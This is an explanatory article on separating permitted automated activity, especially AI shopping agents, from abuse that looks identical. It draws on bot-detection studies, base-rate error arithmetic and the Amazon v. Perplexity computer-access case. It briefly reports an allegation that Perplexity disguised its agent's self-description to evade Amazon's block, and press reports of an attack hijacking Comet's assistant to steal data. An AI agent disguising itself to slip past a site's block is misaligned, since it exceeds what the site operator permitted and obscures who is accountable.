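# Rules that separate permitted automation from abuse that looks the same

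## Why permitted and forbidden automation can look the same

Laws, contracts and technical standards govern what software may do on websites and in financial markets. Some of their rules separate acts that are easy to tell apart, such as reading a public page and breaking into a database. Others must permit one automated act and forbid another that looks the same to whoever enforces the rule. This problem is older than artificial intelligence, but it has spread since companies began selling AI agents, which are programs that use a language model to choose and carry out steps, such as browsing or buying, towards a user's goal.

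Suppose a retailer puts a games console on sale. One early order comes from an AI agent whose user has told it to buy one as soon as it appears. Another comes from a program belonging to a reseller, who wants forty and plans to sell them at twice the price. Each program loads the product page, puts one console in the basket, enters an address and pays. The first purchase affects the developer that makes the agent, the user it acts for, and the site operator whose website it uses. The site operator may welcome the agent's order but still want to refuse the reseller's.

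A trader on a stock exchange offers to buy 500 shares at $20, then cancels when bad news arrives and the price starts to fall. A second trader places the same order but intends from the start to cancel it before it is executed. The order is meant to make demand look stronger than it is, so that other people raise their bids and the trader can sell to them at a better price. Placing an order with the intent to cancel it before execution is called spoofing, and US law forbids it. In both cases the exchange receives one order and one cancellation.

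Two acts are observationally equivalent when a given observer cannot tell them apart with the signals it has at the time. Another observer, or the same one later, may be able to. A retailer that compares delivery addresses a week later may find that forty consoles went to one garage, and an investigator who reads the second trader's messages may find the plan written out. By then the consoles are gone and other people have traded at the distorted price. An observer who must decide earlier risks false refusal, which is blocking or punishing a legitimate act, and false admission, which is letting an abusive one through.

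### What a web server receives

Browsers and websites exchange short messages under a standard called HTTP, available from the RFC Editor. The standard's sample request has four lines. The first identifies the file the sender wants. The others give the site's name, the sender's preferred languages (English and Māori) and a self-description called the User-Agent, here the name and version of a command-line download tool. The server also gets an IP address to which it can send the reply. If the visitor has signed in, the request normally carries a short code that ties it to an account.

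HTTP requests don't reliably show whether a person is present. The HTTP standard defines a "user agent" as any program that starts a request, and its examples include web-crawling robots, household scales and light bulbs. Requests can include the email address of the person responsible for the program. Robots should provide one, but the standard warns servers against using it to control access. Under the standard, a program that identifies itself as a different one isn't necessarily acting in bad faith, since the server can assume that the user wants pages suited to the program named.

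Nottingham (2026), in *Use Cases for Authentication of Web Bots*, a draft for an internet standards group, calls the User-Agent "trivially spoofed", so sites have to identify bots mainly by IP address. This works poorly because blocking an address also blocks everyone else who uses it while the block lasts, and people blocked by mistake don't learn why they were blocked or how to fix it.

A site can collect more if it tries. Kang, Jeong and colleagues (2026), in *Whose Agent Are You?*, built a test site that logged each visitor's address, request timing, header fields and the settings the visitor's software proposed when opening an encrypted connection, which vary from program to program. A script in the page recorded clicks, typing, scrolling and mouse movement to the millisecond. Researchers have measured how well such traces indicate what kind of program is visiting, but the traces don't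 show what the buyer wants the console for.

A server cannot tell from a request whom a program is acting for, what that person told it to do, how many other accounts that person controls, or what will happen to the goods or data afterwards. The request also does not establish authorization, the permission that makes access lawful. A correct password suggests that the account holder agreed to the visit, but the parties to *Amazon v. Perplexity*, a lawsuit over a shopping agent, disagree about whether the site operator also had to agree.

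### What an exchange receives

An exchange has better information about identity. Each order arrives through a firm the exchange has admitted and carries an identifier for the account or trader behind it. Some exchanges also require a flag showing whether a person or a program entered the order. An order specifies the security, whether the trader is buying or selling, the quantity and usually a price, and a cancellation identifies the order it withdraws. The exchange precisely timestamps every message and keeps the whole sequence, so its staff can reconstruct everything an account did there on a given day.

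They still lack the fact that defines spoofing, which is what the trader meant to do with the order when placing it. The cancellation is weak evidence, because honest traders cancel constantly. Market makers, the firms that stand ready to buy and sell all day, withdraw and replace their quotes whenever prices move. The exchange may also be unable to see what the same trader is doing on another exchange or through another broker. One cancelled order shows almost nothing, but a thousand large orders, each withdrawn just after a small order on the opposite side has gone through, are hard to explain innocently, and prosecutors have relied on such patterns in spoofing cases.

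A website often does not know who is running an automated client, and better identification would at least give the site's operator someone to hold responsible. An exchange, by contrast, usually knows who placed a cancelled order, and attaching more identifiers to it would not help determine the order's purpose.

### The kinds of web bot

A bot is, loosely, a program that makes web requests without a person directing each one, and scraping means using such programs to collect data from websites. *FP-Agent* (Wang, Shafiq and Vekaria, 2026) sorts the bots behind AI products into four kinds. Training crawlers collect pages that a developer will use to train its models. Search crawlers build an index so that an AI product can find pages later. On-demand fetchers retrieve a page when a user asks something that requires it. Browsing agents use a site as a customer would, by clicking, filling in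 forms and placing orders.

These differences matter to site operators, who may want to keep their pages out of training data and still admit some agents (Fayolle, Laperdrix and colleagues, 2026, *On the Internet, Nobody Knows You're an LLM Bot*). They can often do this for the first three kinds because the large developers label their bots. OpenAI calls its training crawler GPTBot, its search crawler OAI-SearchBot and its fetcher ChatGPT-User, and publishes the IP addresses they use. Anthropic's equivalents are ClaudeBot, Claude-SearchBot and Claude-User.

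Site operators rely almost entirely on a crawler's label to tell whether it is fetching a page for training or for search, because the page and the kind of request are the same. According to OpenAI's documentation, if a site admits both its training and search crawlers, the company may visit once and use the result for both purposes. The purpose depends on what the company does with the page afterwards, and the site operator has to take the company's word for it. The text OAI-SearchBot sends to identify itself begins with what a Chrome browser on a Mac would send, with the bot's name added near the end.

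### Agents in the user's own browser

Older bots were easier to spot. Fayolle and colleagues explain that the simplest scraping tools download a page's raw text but cannot run the small programs inside it, which every modern browser can do. More elaborate tools drive a real browser, but they follow a fixed script and tend to fail when they encounter something unexpected on a page. Many bots also connect from data centres, which few human shoppers do.

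Some agents keep part of that difference because they run on a developer's servers. A few also identify themselves. According to OpenAI's *ChatGPT Work's Cloud browser allowlisting*, the cloud browser attaches a cryptographic signature to its requests, which a site can check against a public key. (At launch, this browser could not sign in to websites or complete payments, so it could not have bought the console.) The signature matters because the other fields in a request may reveal little. When the developer Simon Willison inspected requests from ChatGPT agent, an earlier OpenAI product, he found that they described the browser as Chrome and that a separate signature field pointed to ChatGPT.

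An agent on the user's own machine removes most of the remaining differences between automated and human visits. It may be a browser extension, like the one that lets Anthropic's Claude model act on websites for a user, or a complete browser with an agent built in. Fayolle and colleagues observe that because its requests leave from the user's home or office connection, it inherits that address's good reputation. Many such agents use Chromium, the open-source software beneath Chrome, and send the same generic self-description as millions of people's browsers. Wang and colleagues conclude that sites cannot distinguish these agents from humans by address and self-description alone. The login is also real, since browser agents can reach the passwords, email and financial accounts stored in the user's browser, according to *Privacy Practices of Browser Agents* (2025). The differences that remain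 are mostly in behavior, such as how the visitor types, scrolls and moves the mouse.

*Identity Management for Agentic AI* (South, 2025), written for the OpenID Foundation, a standards body for online identity, treats this as a failure of accountability. An agent that uses its user's credentials impersonates the user, so the record shows only one actor. The paper argues for delegation instead, in which the agent proves what the user has allowed it to do and remains identifiable as separate from the user.

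Better detection would solve only part of the problem. In *The age of agents*, a 2025 article for the web-security company Cloudflare, Lee notes that a crawler works for the company that owns it, while an agent works for whichever customer is directing it, and that this blurs the line between benign and malicious bots. The shopper and the reseller could subscribe to the same agent. Detecting that agent every time would not help the site's operators decide which of the two to serve.

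### Four kinds of rule

A rule that separates acts that look the same must rest on some fact other than their appearance. Useful questions about any such rule are what that fact is, who checks it, and when. Actual legal regimes often mix the four kinds below.

Under an **intent-based rule**, the same outward act is lawful or unlawful depending on the actor's purpose. For example, a trader may cancel an order but may not place one intending to cancel it. Nobody can check intent when the trader places the order, so regulators and courts reconstruct it months or years later from messages, testimony and trading records. An intent-based rule can therefore draw the line exactly where lawmakers want it, but proving intent is slow and expensive, and the rule does little to stop the order from reaching the market.

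A **registration-based rule** treats actors differently depending on whether they have identified themselves or obtained approval beforehand. For example, a site might admit an agent whose requests carry a recognised signature and reject the same requests unsigned. Under Cloudflare's "signed agents" scheme, which Lee describes, the platform that runs the agent signs the requests, Cloudflare verifies the signatures, and the agent has to comply with Cloudflare's policy. Most of the judgement happens when someone vets the applicant, and a machine can then check each visit automatically. But the signature proves only what the signer put into it. If it identifies only the platform, a reseller who rents a browser there has the same credential as a shopper who does.

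"One console per account" is a **capability-based rule**, a rule that bans certain tools or limits what any actor can do, whatever the actor's purpose or identity. So is a ban on software built to get round that limit. The retailer can enforce the limit at checkout without asking about motives, and a regulator enforcing the ban would look at the tool and its seller, perhaps before anyone had used it. Rescorla and Barnes (2026) observe in *Anonymous Bot Authentication* that sites welcome some bot traffic only up to a certain rate, and they propose a way to separate wanted from unwanted requests without tying each to a particular sender. Such limits also block some legitimate uses, such as a parent buying two consoles for twins. And a cap per account does little to stop resellers unless the retailer can tell that forty accounts belong to one person, which requires information about identity.

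With an **effects-based rule**, liability depends on the result of an act, such as a distorted price or an overloaded server. Whoever knocks a website offline with a flood of requests is liable for the damage, whether the requests came from a person, an agent or a badly programmed device. A ceiling of ten requests a second, by contrast, is capability-based, because it binds everyone before any harm occurs. The site operator can measure the load as it happens, and a court can assess the loss later. Nottingham remarks that a site which treats abuse as a matter of behaviour doesn't need to identify the bot, or even to tell bots from people. An effects-based rule works well for floods of traffic but less well for the console, because each purchase takes one unit out of stock whoever makes it, and the harm from resale appears only when someone adds up the reseller's forty purchases.

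## How far the resemblance goes, and what errors it causes

Because signals are noisy, an exact definition of observational equivalence needs probabilities. Two kinds of act are equivalent for an observer at a given moment if every set of signals it could have received by then is equally likely under both. Suppose a retailer believes that one order in a hundred comes from a reseller. If resellers' orders are equivalent to ordinary shoppers' orders, the retailer has no reason to revise that estimate after looking at an order. If the order shows a signal that is ten times as likely from a reseller as from an ordinary shopper, the odds rise tenfold, and the probability rises from 1 in 100 to about 1 in 11. Most real cases fall between perfect equivalence and certainty.

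Some acts are identical when they happen and differ only in what follows. Suppose two people each buy a games console as a birthday present, but one recipient already owns a console, so that buyer sells the present at a profit. Both buyers had the same purpose at checkout, so even a well-informed observer could not have told the purchases apart. A rule that treats these buyers differently has to apply to the resale. Similarly, when a single crawler visit serves both search and training, the site operator cannot allow the request for one use and block it for the other, so a rule that separates the two has to apply to how the content is used afterward.

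More often the acts do differ, but someone other than the site holds the facts that distinguish them. A developer that runs an agent on its own servers has the shopper's instruction to buy one console, but the retailer does not. According to Cloudflare's *Moving past bots vs. humans* (2026), publishers similarly cannot tell whether an article will go into one reader's private summary or help train a model for a million users. More information would help if the party holding it shared it and the site had reason to believe it.

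Sometimes the evidence does not exist yet, as when the reseller has placed only the first of forty orders. Elmore and Wolters explain in *Introducing Precursor*, a 2026 article on a Cloudflare product that watches a visitor's behaviour throughout a session, that modern automation can look legitimate in short bursts and becomes recognisable only over a longer period. A few weeks after the product's launch, Lee and Elmore reported in *Unveiling good and bad behaviors on the Agentic Internet* that suspicious behaviour often happens in the middle of a session, after a check at the start would have finished. Waiting improves the evidence, but the site has to keep serving the visitor in the meantime.

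### What detectors can tell apart

In May 2026 Wang and colleagues published the FP-Agent study, which measured how closely browsing agents resemble people. Seven agents, including OpenAI's ChatGPT Agent, Anthropic's Claude for Chrome and Perplexity's Comet, each completed 1,000 runs on a test website, divided among booking a flight, shopping and replying in a forum. Fifty-six undergraduates added 546 runs on their own computers. The site recorded 418 features of each visitor's browser and machine, such as screen size and installed fonts, and 50 features of behaviour, such as the time between keystrokes. The researchers trained a classifier on 80% of the runs, then used it to classify each remaining run as human or as a specific one of the seven agents.

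They scored it by F1, which has a maximum of 1 and is high only when precision and recall are both high. Precision is the share of runs given a label that belong under it, and recall is the share of runs belonging under a label that receive it. The classifier scored 0.82 with browser features alone and 0.999 with behaviour alone. Most agents made the pointer appear at a button without moving there, and entered text far faster and more evenly than the students did. The errors with browser features arose mainly because three of the agents looked alike when they ran on the same Mac. No student's browser matched an agent's, but Wang and colleagues caution that this may only be because the students used their own machines.

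The score of 0.999 applies to agents and tasks that the classifier had already seen. When the researchers trained it on two tasks and tested it on the third, the score from behaviour alone fell to between 0.63 and 0.80, although adding browser features brought it back above 0.93. The classifier has no label for any agent beyond the seven it was trained on. Developers can change how their agents type or scroll with any update, and ChatGPT Agent's browser features did change during the study. The classifier needed about three minutes of behaviour to reach its best performance, by which time the agents had typically finished the task. With browser features, it needed about one minute.

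Wang and colleagues also tested their site with Cloudflare's free bot controls, using the settings that block AI bots. Cloudflare fully blocked only one of the seven agents, Manus, while FP-Agent detected all seven. The comparison favours FP-Agent because it had been trained on those seven agents, whereas the free controls mostly block crawlers and fetchers that Cloudflare already knows. Manus is in Cloudflare's directory of verified bots, so Cloudflare probably recognised it because it identified itself.

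An agent that looks just like a person in its address and self-description may still be easy to pick out for an observer who records more. Fayolle and colleagues examined single requests rather than behaviour, combining browser features with details of the network connection and the request headers. They could tell all six of the agents they tested from people and from one another. However, their sample of human traffic came from their own machines and was much narrower than a shop's customers. Kang and colleagues also combined several layers of signals and set out to attribute visits to particular agent systems.

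A detector's errors also depend on which labels it can assign. Commercial systems have traditionally classified visitors as human or bot. Choudhary, Skhab and colleagues (2026), in *What Does It Take to Detect an AI Agent?*, trained four models with only those two labels, then tested them on sessions in which Claude operated a Chrome browser. Three of the models labelled between 30% and 39% of the agent sessions human, while the fourth labelled them all bots. Once the researchers added a third label, "agent", their models identified every agent session. This is limited evidence, because all the agent sessions came from one set-up and the researchers generated the bot data artificially. The human data came from people solving CAPTCHAs, the puzzles that sites use to screen out bots, whereas Claude filled in forms and read Wikipedia, so the models may have partly learned to tell those activities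 apart.

*Proof-of-Agentness* (Xu and Li, October 2026) considers a service that wants agents as customers but has a problem with simple scripts, which can submit junk at almost no cost. Xu and Li therefore try two ways of getting evidence that a language model is taking part in the visit.

One is a reading test. The service fills a template with random names and values to produce a report of roughly 600 to 1,100 words, then asks a question whose answer it can compute. In one example, the report scatters laboratory measurements among irrelevant numbers over several paragraphs, and the test-taker must identify which of two receptors had the higher value on one measure. Eight language models each attempted the same 100 questions and together got 96.5% right (772 of 800). Two scripts that matched keywords and simple patterns scored 21% and 4%. On average, a model used 1,647 tokens on the test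 (tokens are the fragments of text by which developers usually charge), and the models' median response times ranged from 1.4 to 6.1 seconds. Both scripts were fairly basic, so better ones might narrow the gap.

The alternative is to watch how visitors behave. Xu and Li recorded 720 visits to a test shop by twelve people, several scripted bots and three agents, all doing three shopping tasks. Four classifiers sorted the visits into human, bot and agent with an average accuracy of 95.8%, each tested on a task left out of its training. Every mistake was a confusion between bots and agents.

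That last result comes from 24 human visits, made by four people. Even if the visits had been independent, a classifier that wrongly flagged 12% of human visits would have about a one in twenty chance of being right on all 24. The experiment therefore cannot rule out an error rate that would do serious harm on a busy site. Xu and Li call for a larger study.

### Automation and abuse are separate questions

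None of these experiments required a classifier to separate abusive visits from legitimate ones. The labels were "human", "bot", "agent" or the name of a product, and Wang and colleagues describe their aim as detecting agents "regardless of intent". Nearly perfect scores on that task do not show whether a site can tell a reseller's agent from a shopper's, particularly if both use the same product.

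Xu and Li acknowledge that a malicious agent can pass their reading test, much as a malicious person can solve a CAPTCHA. They hope the cost of running a model will make bulk abuse less profitable. That could deter someone who posts a million junk messages. But a reseller who took the test once for each of forty consoles would use fewer than 70,000 tokens, which would cost very little compared with the profit on a single console.

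Bot detection also misses abuse by people. A reseller can pay ten students to click through the checkout by hand, and all of them will pass as human because they are. Cloudflare, which sells bot detection, acknowledges that "there are wanted bots and there are unwanted humans." It sees no meaningful difference between an AI assistant that books concert tickets and a person who books the same tickets manually. In its view, the site needs to know whether the visitor is using the service as intended.

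A single label may not fit a whole visit. Lee and Elmore describe sessions that pass from a person to an agent and back, for example when someone browses a shop and then has the agent check out. A site that blocks the session at the handover turns away a customer who has already chosen something to buy.

Knowing that a visitor is automated still has some value. If most resellers use software and few ordinary shoppers do, an automated visitor is more likely to be abusive. How much more likely depends on how many legitimate visitors are automated, and that number changes as people adopt agents.

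### How often a flag is right

Suppose a site receives 1,000,000 visits, of which 1% are abusive. It uses a detector for abuse itself, which none of the studies above tested. The detector catches 95% of abusive visits and wrongly flags 2% of the others. It therefore flags 9,500 of the 10,000 abusive visits and 19,800 of the 990,000 legitimate ones. If the site blocks all 29,300 flagged visits, about two-thirds of the visits it blocks are legitimate, even though the detector makes few mistakes about either group.

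If the site blocks every flagged visit, it prevents 9,500 false admissions and causes 19,800 false refusals. Blocking is therefore worthwhile only if admitting an abusive visit does more than about 2.1 times as much harm as refusing a legitimate one (19,800 divided by 9,500). A bank guarding against account theft would easily meet that condition, but a newspaper worried about a few extra page loads might not.

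The share of visits that are abusive, known as the base rate, matters as much as the detector. The same detector gives very different results on different sites:

| Abusive share of visits | Abusive visits flagged | Legitimate visits flagged | Flags that are right | Blocking pays if an admitted abuse costs more than |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1% | 950 | 19,980 | 4.5% | 21 refusals |
| 1% | 9,500 | 19,800 | 32% | 2.1 refusals |
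| 5% | 47,500 | 19,000 | 71% | 0.4 refusals |
| 20% | 190,000 | 16,000 | 92% | 0.08 refusals |

A shop might have a base rate of 20% in the first minutes of a console launch and 0.1% on an ordinary Tuesday, so a setting that works for one could work badly for the other. Web-wide averages are a poor substitute for a site's own figure, and they disagree. Fayolle and colleagues cite an estimate that "bad bots" make up about 14% of all traffic. Wang and colleagues cite figures of 51% for bots' share of traffic and up to 37% for the malicious share of those bots, which would put bad bots as high as 19% of all traffic.

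When abuse is rare, a site gains more by reducing wrong flags than by catching the last few abusers. At a base rate of 1%, if a detector caught every abusive visit but still wrongly flagged 2% of the others, 34% of its flags would be correct, barely more than before. Cutting that 2% to 0.2% would raise the share of correct flags to 83%.

Suppose a perfect detector of automation replaces the abuse detector. If all 10,000 abusive visits are automated, and another 50,000 visits come from agents shopping honestly for their users, it flags all 60,000 and no human visits. Only one flag in six points to abuse, so blocking flagged visits is worthwhile only if admitting one abusive visit does more harm than refusing five honest ones. If visits from honest agents grow to 200,000, fewer than one flag in twenty points to abuse, even though the detector still identifies automation perfectly.

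At a console launch, the two losses fall on different parties, though these sums treat them as falling on one. The shop will sell every unit whomever it turns away, so it loses little beyond goodwill when it wrongly refuses a shopper, while the shopper loses the console. A shop that counts only its own losses will block more people than it would if it had to bear the shoppers' losses too.

A site can also reduce the harm of a wrong flag by responding with something milder than a block. Lee and Elmore describe a planned Cloudflare feature that would put legitimate automated visitors, such as shopping agents, in a queue. *FP-Inconsistent* (2024), a study of bot detection by Venugopalan and colleagues, recommends answering a flag with a CAPTCHA, so that a real person can get through. Neither response helps the site determine what the visitor wants.

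### Evidence on who is refused

The usual way of counting errors leaves out some refusals of permitted automation. *FP-Inconsistent* defines a false positive as a real user whom the detector takes for a bot. Its detector had a low but non-zero rate of these, and some privacy tools could trigger them. Under that definition, turning away an honest shopper's agent is not an error, because the agent is automated.

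*Detecting Bot Detection* (Gundelach, Mühlhauser and Herrmann, 2026) measured how often websites block the automated browsers that researchers use to study the web. The researchers visited 10,000 popular websites with four browser set-ups, for 40,000 visits in all. Sites blocked 15% of visits by a version of Chromium running without a visible window and about 7% of visits by the other three. The researchers attribute 82% of the blocks to bot detection. They could confirm the vendor responsible for most of these, and inferred the rest from sites that blocked some set-ups but let in others. Block rates varied with the company delivering the site, from 37% for sites behind Cloudflare to 26% for those behind its competitor Akamai.

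These visits were harmless, but not every block was a mistake, since an operator may want no crawlers at all. Still, blocking can harm research in ways that operators do not see. Gundelach and colleagues reviewed 81 studies from 2020 to 2025 that had used automated browsers, and 83% did not discuss blocking. Published findings about online tracking or security may therefore describe only the sites that let the researchers in.

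These rules also catch people. In *One IP address, many users*, a 2025 article for Cloudflare, Giotsas and Fayed looked at internet providers that put hundreds or thousands of customers behind a single IP address because addresses are scarce. On average, Cloudflare's systems classed 7% of requests from these shared addresses as automated, compared with 13.1% from other addresses. Yet websites using Cloudflare limited the shared addresses' traffic three times as often, probably because a limit per address counts a thousand people as one visitor. Giotsas and Fayed counted restricted addresses, not refused people, so their data do not give a rate of false refusal. The data do indicate that refusals are concentrated in Africa and in Central and Southeast Asia, where address sharing is most common. The customers affected usually don't know that they share an address.

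CAPTCHAs can block disabled people. *Inaccessibility of CAPTCHA* (2021), a note from the web standards body W3C, explains that any task meant to be easy for humans and hard for machines will shut out many people with disabilities. Blind people can't identify what is in a picture, and audio versions are little use to deaf people. Smashing Magazine's *The Accessibility Problem With Authentication Methods Like CAPTCHA* (2025) reports a 2023–24 survey in which users of screen readers, programs that read a page aloud, ranked CAPTCHAs as the most problematic thing they meet online. CAPTCHAs have ranked roughly that high for more than a decade. The ranking is good evidence that they are a serious barrier, but it doesn't show how often people fail to get past them.

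Checks that run invisibly in the background spare visitors the puzzle but can still disadvantage disabled people. *CAPTCHA, when security takes precedence over accessibility* (2025), from the Luxembourg government's accessibility portal (accessibilite.public.lu), warns that such checks compare visitors with a "normal" user who may not resemble a disabled one. Screen-reader users generally navigate with a keyboard rather than a mouse, and in the FP-Agent study, mouse movement was among the strongest signs that a visitor was human. Wang and colleagues acknowledge that their undergraduates do not represent the full range of human behaviour, so their scores cannot show how the classifier would treat a blind shopper. If it flagged that shopper, and the site followed the common advice to offer a CAPTCHA instead of a block, the shopper would face the test that screen-reader users rank worst.

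## Whose permission counts in computer-access law

A retailer that can't tell a shopper's agent from a reseller's bot can still announce that it allows neither on its website. If the agent comes anyway, the retailer may ask a court to stop it. The court then has to decide whose permission counts, because the shopper, who has an account and a password, has permitted the visit, but the retailer, which owns the computers, has not. The law can side with either of them, and it can also treat some visits, such as opening a page that anyone can read, as needing nobody's permission.

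In *AI Agents and the CFAA*, the law professor Orin Kerr (2026) asked whether an AI company commits a federal hacking crime when its agent helps a customer shop at Amazon at the customer's request but against Amazon's wishes. Kerr was writing about *Amazon v. Perplexity*. Two months later, that case produced the first federal appeals ruling on AI agents under US computer-crime law, according to Wilson Sonsini's *Ninth Circuit Addresses CFAA and Agentic AI Tools in Groundbreaking Decision* (2026). Three older cases had given each side reason to expect to win.

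### The federal statute and California's

Congress passed the first version of the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act (CFAA) in 1984 to deal with hacking. It covered only computers that held national-security or financial data or that worked for the government. In 1996 Congress extended it to any "protected computer", a term that includes any computer used in interstate commerce and so, in practice, any web server. The CFAA is mainly a criminal statute, but victims can also sue under it. Judge Milan Smith (2026), in *Amazon.com Services, LLC v. Perplexity AI, Inc*, lists what a plaintiff must show under the provision that matters here:

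1. The defendant intentionally accessed a computer.
2. It did so without authorization, or went beyond the access it had.
3. It obtained information by doing so.
4. The information came from a protected computer.
5. One or more people lost at least $5,000 as a result within a year.

The statute defines neither "access" nor "authorization", and most of the argument has been about what those two words mean. The $5,000 threshold is easier to meet than it looks. In Amazon's case, the trial judge counted the hours Amazon's employees had spent building tools to keep Perplexity's agent out. By that reasoning, a site can reach the threshold through its own work to block a visitor. The appeals court did not say whether that is right.

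"Intentionally" means that the defendant intended to get in, whatever they planned to do there. A neighbouring provision requires intent to defraud as well as missing authorization. Amazon also sued under that provision, but the trial judge's written order did not address it.

California's parallel statute, the 1987 Comprehensive Computer Data Access and Fraud Act (CDAFA), applies to anyone who knowingly and without permission accesses a computer or causes someone or something else to access it. Amazon argued that this law is broader than the CFAA because it defines access more widely, has simpler rules on permission and doesn't require proof that the defendant obtained information.

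### Power Ventures: the operator can overrule the user

Power Ventures ran a website that showed people their contacts from several social networks on one page. In 2008 it ran a promotion that rewarded users for inviting friends, and its software sent the invitations through Facebook from the accounts of users who had agreed. Facebook sent Power a cease-and-desist letter and blocked its IP address, but Power continued from other addresses.

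The Ninth Circuit, the federal appeals court for California and other western states, ruled against Power in 2016. The judges compared Power to a man who borrows a friend's key to a safe-deposit box and takes a shotgun to the bank. After the bank throws him out and tells him not to return, he needs the bank's permission to go back in, even though he still has the key and his friend's permission. Jones Day's *Authorized by the User, Blocked by the Platform* (2026) summarises the ruling as holding that a platform may revoke a third party's access even where users have shared their login details, and that continuing after a cease-and-desist letter is unauthorized access.

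The court accepted that, before the letter arrived, Power could reasonably have taken users' consent as permission to use Facebook's computers. It also said that breaking a website's terms of use is not enough by itself to violate the CFAA. But once Facebook had told Power directly to stay out, the users' consent no longer protected Power.

This rule is easy to apply to the games console example. Once a retailer writes to the developer of a shopping agent to refuse access, every later visit by the developer is unauthorized. The retailer doesn't have to detect or prove what the agent's user wants. But the rule treats a parent buying one console the same as a reseller buying forty, and it gives the site operator a veto over any outside help a customer chooses.

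### Van Buren: a bad purpose does not undo permission

Nathan Van Buren, a police sergeant in Georgia, took money to look up a licence plate in a law-enforcement database, using his own valid login. His department allowed searches only for police work, so prosecutors argued that he had exceeded his authorized access by using the database for a private purpose.

The Supreme Court rejected that argument by six votes to three in *Van Buren v. United States* (2021). Under the CFAA's definition, people exceed authorized access when they use permitted access to obtain information they are "not entitled so to obtain". The majority read "so" as referring to obtaining information through a computer the person is allowed to use. On this reading, a person commits the offence by getting into files, folders or databases that are closed to them. Van Buren was allowed to open the licence-plate records,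 so his reason for opening them made no difference. The majority described the test as "gates-up-or-down", meaning that a person either can or cannot enter a computer, or a given part of it.

The justices also worried about the consequences of the prosecutors' reading. Employers commonly restrict work computers to business use. If purpose decided whether access was lawful, an employee who read the news at work could be committing a federal crime. The Ninth Circuit had taken a similar view in *United States v. Nosal* (2012), warning against making people criminals for everyday activity.

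*Van Buren* thus made the CFAA less of an intent-based rule. A court must decide whether access was open to the person at the time, and doesn't have to determine their motive. The CFAA therefore treats a corrupt officer and an honest one alike if both may open the same record, and courts must rely on other laws, such as those against bribery, to distinguish them. Similarly, a reseller who signs in to an ordinary account does not violate the CFAA merely by planning to resell.

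In a footnote, the Supreme Court declined to say whether a gate must be a technical barrier, such as a password, or can also be a term in a contract or policy. This open question is important for websites.

### hiQ: some pages have no gate

hiQ Labs collected information from public LinkedIn profiles and sold employers predictions about which of their staff were likely to leave. LinkedIn told it to stop. On the reasoning in *Power Ventures*, that letter might have ended the matter. Instead hiQ sued and won a preliminary injunction, a temporary order that lasts while a case proceeds, forbidding LinkedIn to block it.

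The Ninth Circuit upheld that order in 2022, after the Supreme Court told it to reconsider the case in light of *Van Buren*. The appeals court sorted computers into those open to the public, those that require authorization the visitor has, and those that require authorization the visitor lacks. Anyone with a browser could open the profiles hiQ copied without authorization, so LinkedIn had none to withdraw when it sent its letter. Power, by contrast, had gone behind Facebook's login page.

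The test in *hiQ* was therefore whether the site had put the information behind a gate. The ruling was preliminary, and the court found only that hiQ had raised serious questions about whether the CFAA applied to it. The ruling also covered only the CFAA, and LinkedIn did better with its contract claims.

Under these cases, a program that reads the console's price from a public page probably needs no permission under the CFAA, but it passes an access restriction when it signs in to an account and pays. The customer is entitled to use the account, but under *Power Ventures* the retailer can exclude a company that the customer has asked to help, and Amazon built its case on that power to exclude.

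### Amazon's complaint about Comet

Perplexity released a web browser called Comet in 2025. Like Chrome, it runs on the user's own computer. It includes an optional AI agent, the Assistant, which can do tasks such as finding and buying a product. Before the release, Amazon told Perplexity's chief executive that the company's AI products were not allowed in Amazon's store. Amazon repeated this after the launch and sued in November 2025.

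Much of the dispute was about identification. Perplexity chose not to use a self-description that would show when the Assistant was at work. In its complaint, quoted in Insurance Journal (2025), Amazon accused Perplexity of purposely configuring its software to hide the agent's activity, and argued that trespass that "involves code rather than a lockpick" is no less unlawful. Amazon had at one point identified and blocked the Assistant. The parties still disagree about whether Perplexity then knowingly changed the self-description to get around the block.

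Perplexity had an obvious reason not to label its agent, because Amazon would have used the label to block it and Perplexity's customers would have lost the service they wanted. A site can therefore expect little from voluntary labels if it offers nothing in return, though this doesn't excuse disguising an agent.

In a letter sent shortly before the lawsuit, Amazon (2025) also objected that Perplexity's terms gave it broad rights to collect passwords, payment methods and shopping histories while disclaiming responsibility for their security. Amazon said the agent gave customers worse service too, for example by not offering to add a product to a delivery already on its way. According to PPC Land's *Amazon sues Perplexity over covert AI agent access to marketplace*, Amazon's legal complaint cited press reports of an attack that hijacks Comet's assistant to steal data. Perplexity called Amazon's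 threats bullying and a danger to users' freedom to choose an assistant.

Judge Maxine Chesney in San Francisco first indicated that the case was close. On 9 March 2026 she granted a preliminary injunction against Perplexity, finding strong evidence that Comet entered accounts "with the Amazon user's permission but without authorization by Amazon". If the operator's permission is what counts, that finding is enough for Amazon to win on authorization.

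The injunction never took effect. Chesney suspended it for a week so that Perplexity could appeal, and the Ninth Circuit then put it on hold, as reported in Bloomberg Law's *Judges Let Perplexity AI Shopping Bots Stay on Amazon for Now* (2026). At the hearing in June, Judge Eric Tung suggested that the user could be seen as handing Perplexity a key, which Perplexity then uses to enter Amazon's computers. "Much of this case turns on the proper analogy," Tung added, in remarks carried by Stockopedia. The key analogy would put Perplexity in the position of the man at the bank.

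### The Ninth Circuit's argument

On 4 August the court set the injunction aside. It did so by looking closely at which computer talks to which.

Suppose a user asks the Assistant to find a kettle on Amazon. The browser on the user's machine requests a page from Amazon and displays it. The Assistant sends a screenshot of the page to Perplexity's servers, which work out the next step and send back an instruction. The Assistant carries out the instruction in the browser, so the next request to Amazon also comes from the user's machine. Smith took the clearest account of this from *Brief of Amici Curiae Electronic Frontier Foundation* (2026), which EFF, a digital-rights group, filed with Mozilla and others. According to the brief, Perplexity's servers never directly access Amazon's.

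The argument then runs as follows:

1. The CFAA punishes "whoever" intentionally accesses a computer, which means a person or an organisation. The Assistant is a tool, so it cannot itself be the one that accesses Amazon.
2. To access a computer is to enter it, as the Supreme Court held in *Van Buren*.
3. Perplexity's computers do not communicate directly with Amazon's. The user's browser does.
4. Perplexity may receive screenshots and send instructions, but doing so does not by itself amount to entering Amazon's computers.
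5. So it is the user who accesses Amazon, with the Assistant's help.

Amazon needed to show that Perplexity had accessed Amazon's computers, and Smith concluded that it probably could not. The California claim failed for the same reason.

The judges found support in the rule of lenity, under which courts resolve real ambiguity in a criminal statute in the defendant's favour. The CFAA means the same thing in civil and criminal cases, so the rule helped Perplexity even though nobody had charged it with a crime. The judges reasoned that if Perplexity were breaking the law, its users might be guilty of conspiracy or aiding and abetting. They doubted that Congress had meant to expose people to prosecution for shopping with an AI assistant.

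They also found Amazon's evidence of harm unconvincing. Its witnesses had said that the Assistant "may not" choose the best price or delivery method. Only one of the security risks its expert described involved a shopping site, and that site wasn't Amazon. Perplexity also argued that the expert could not fully reproduce the risks.

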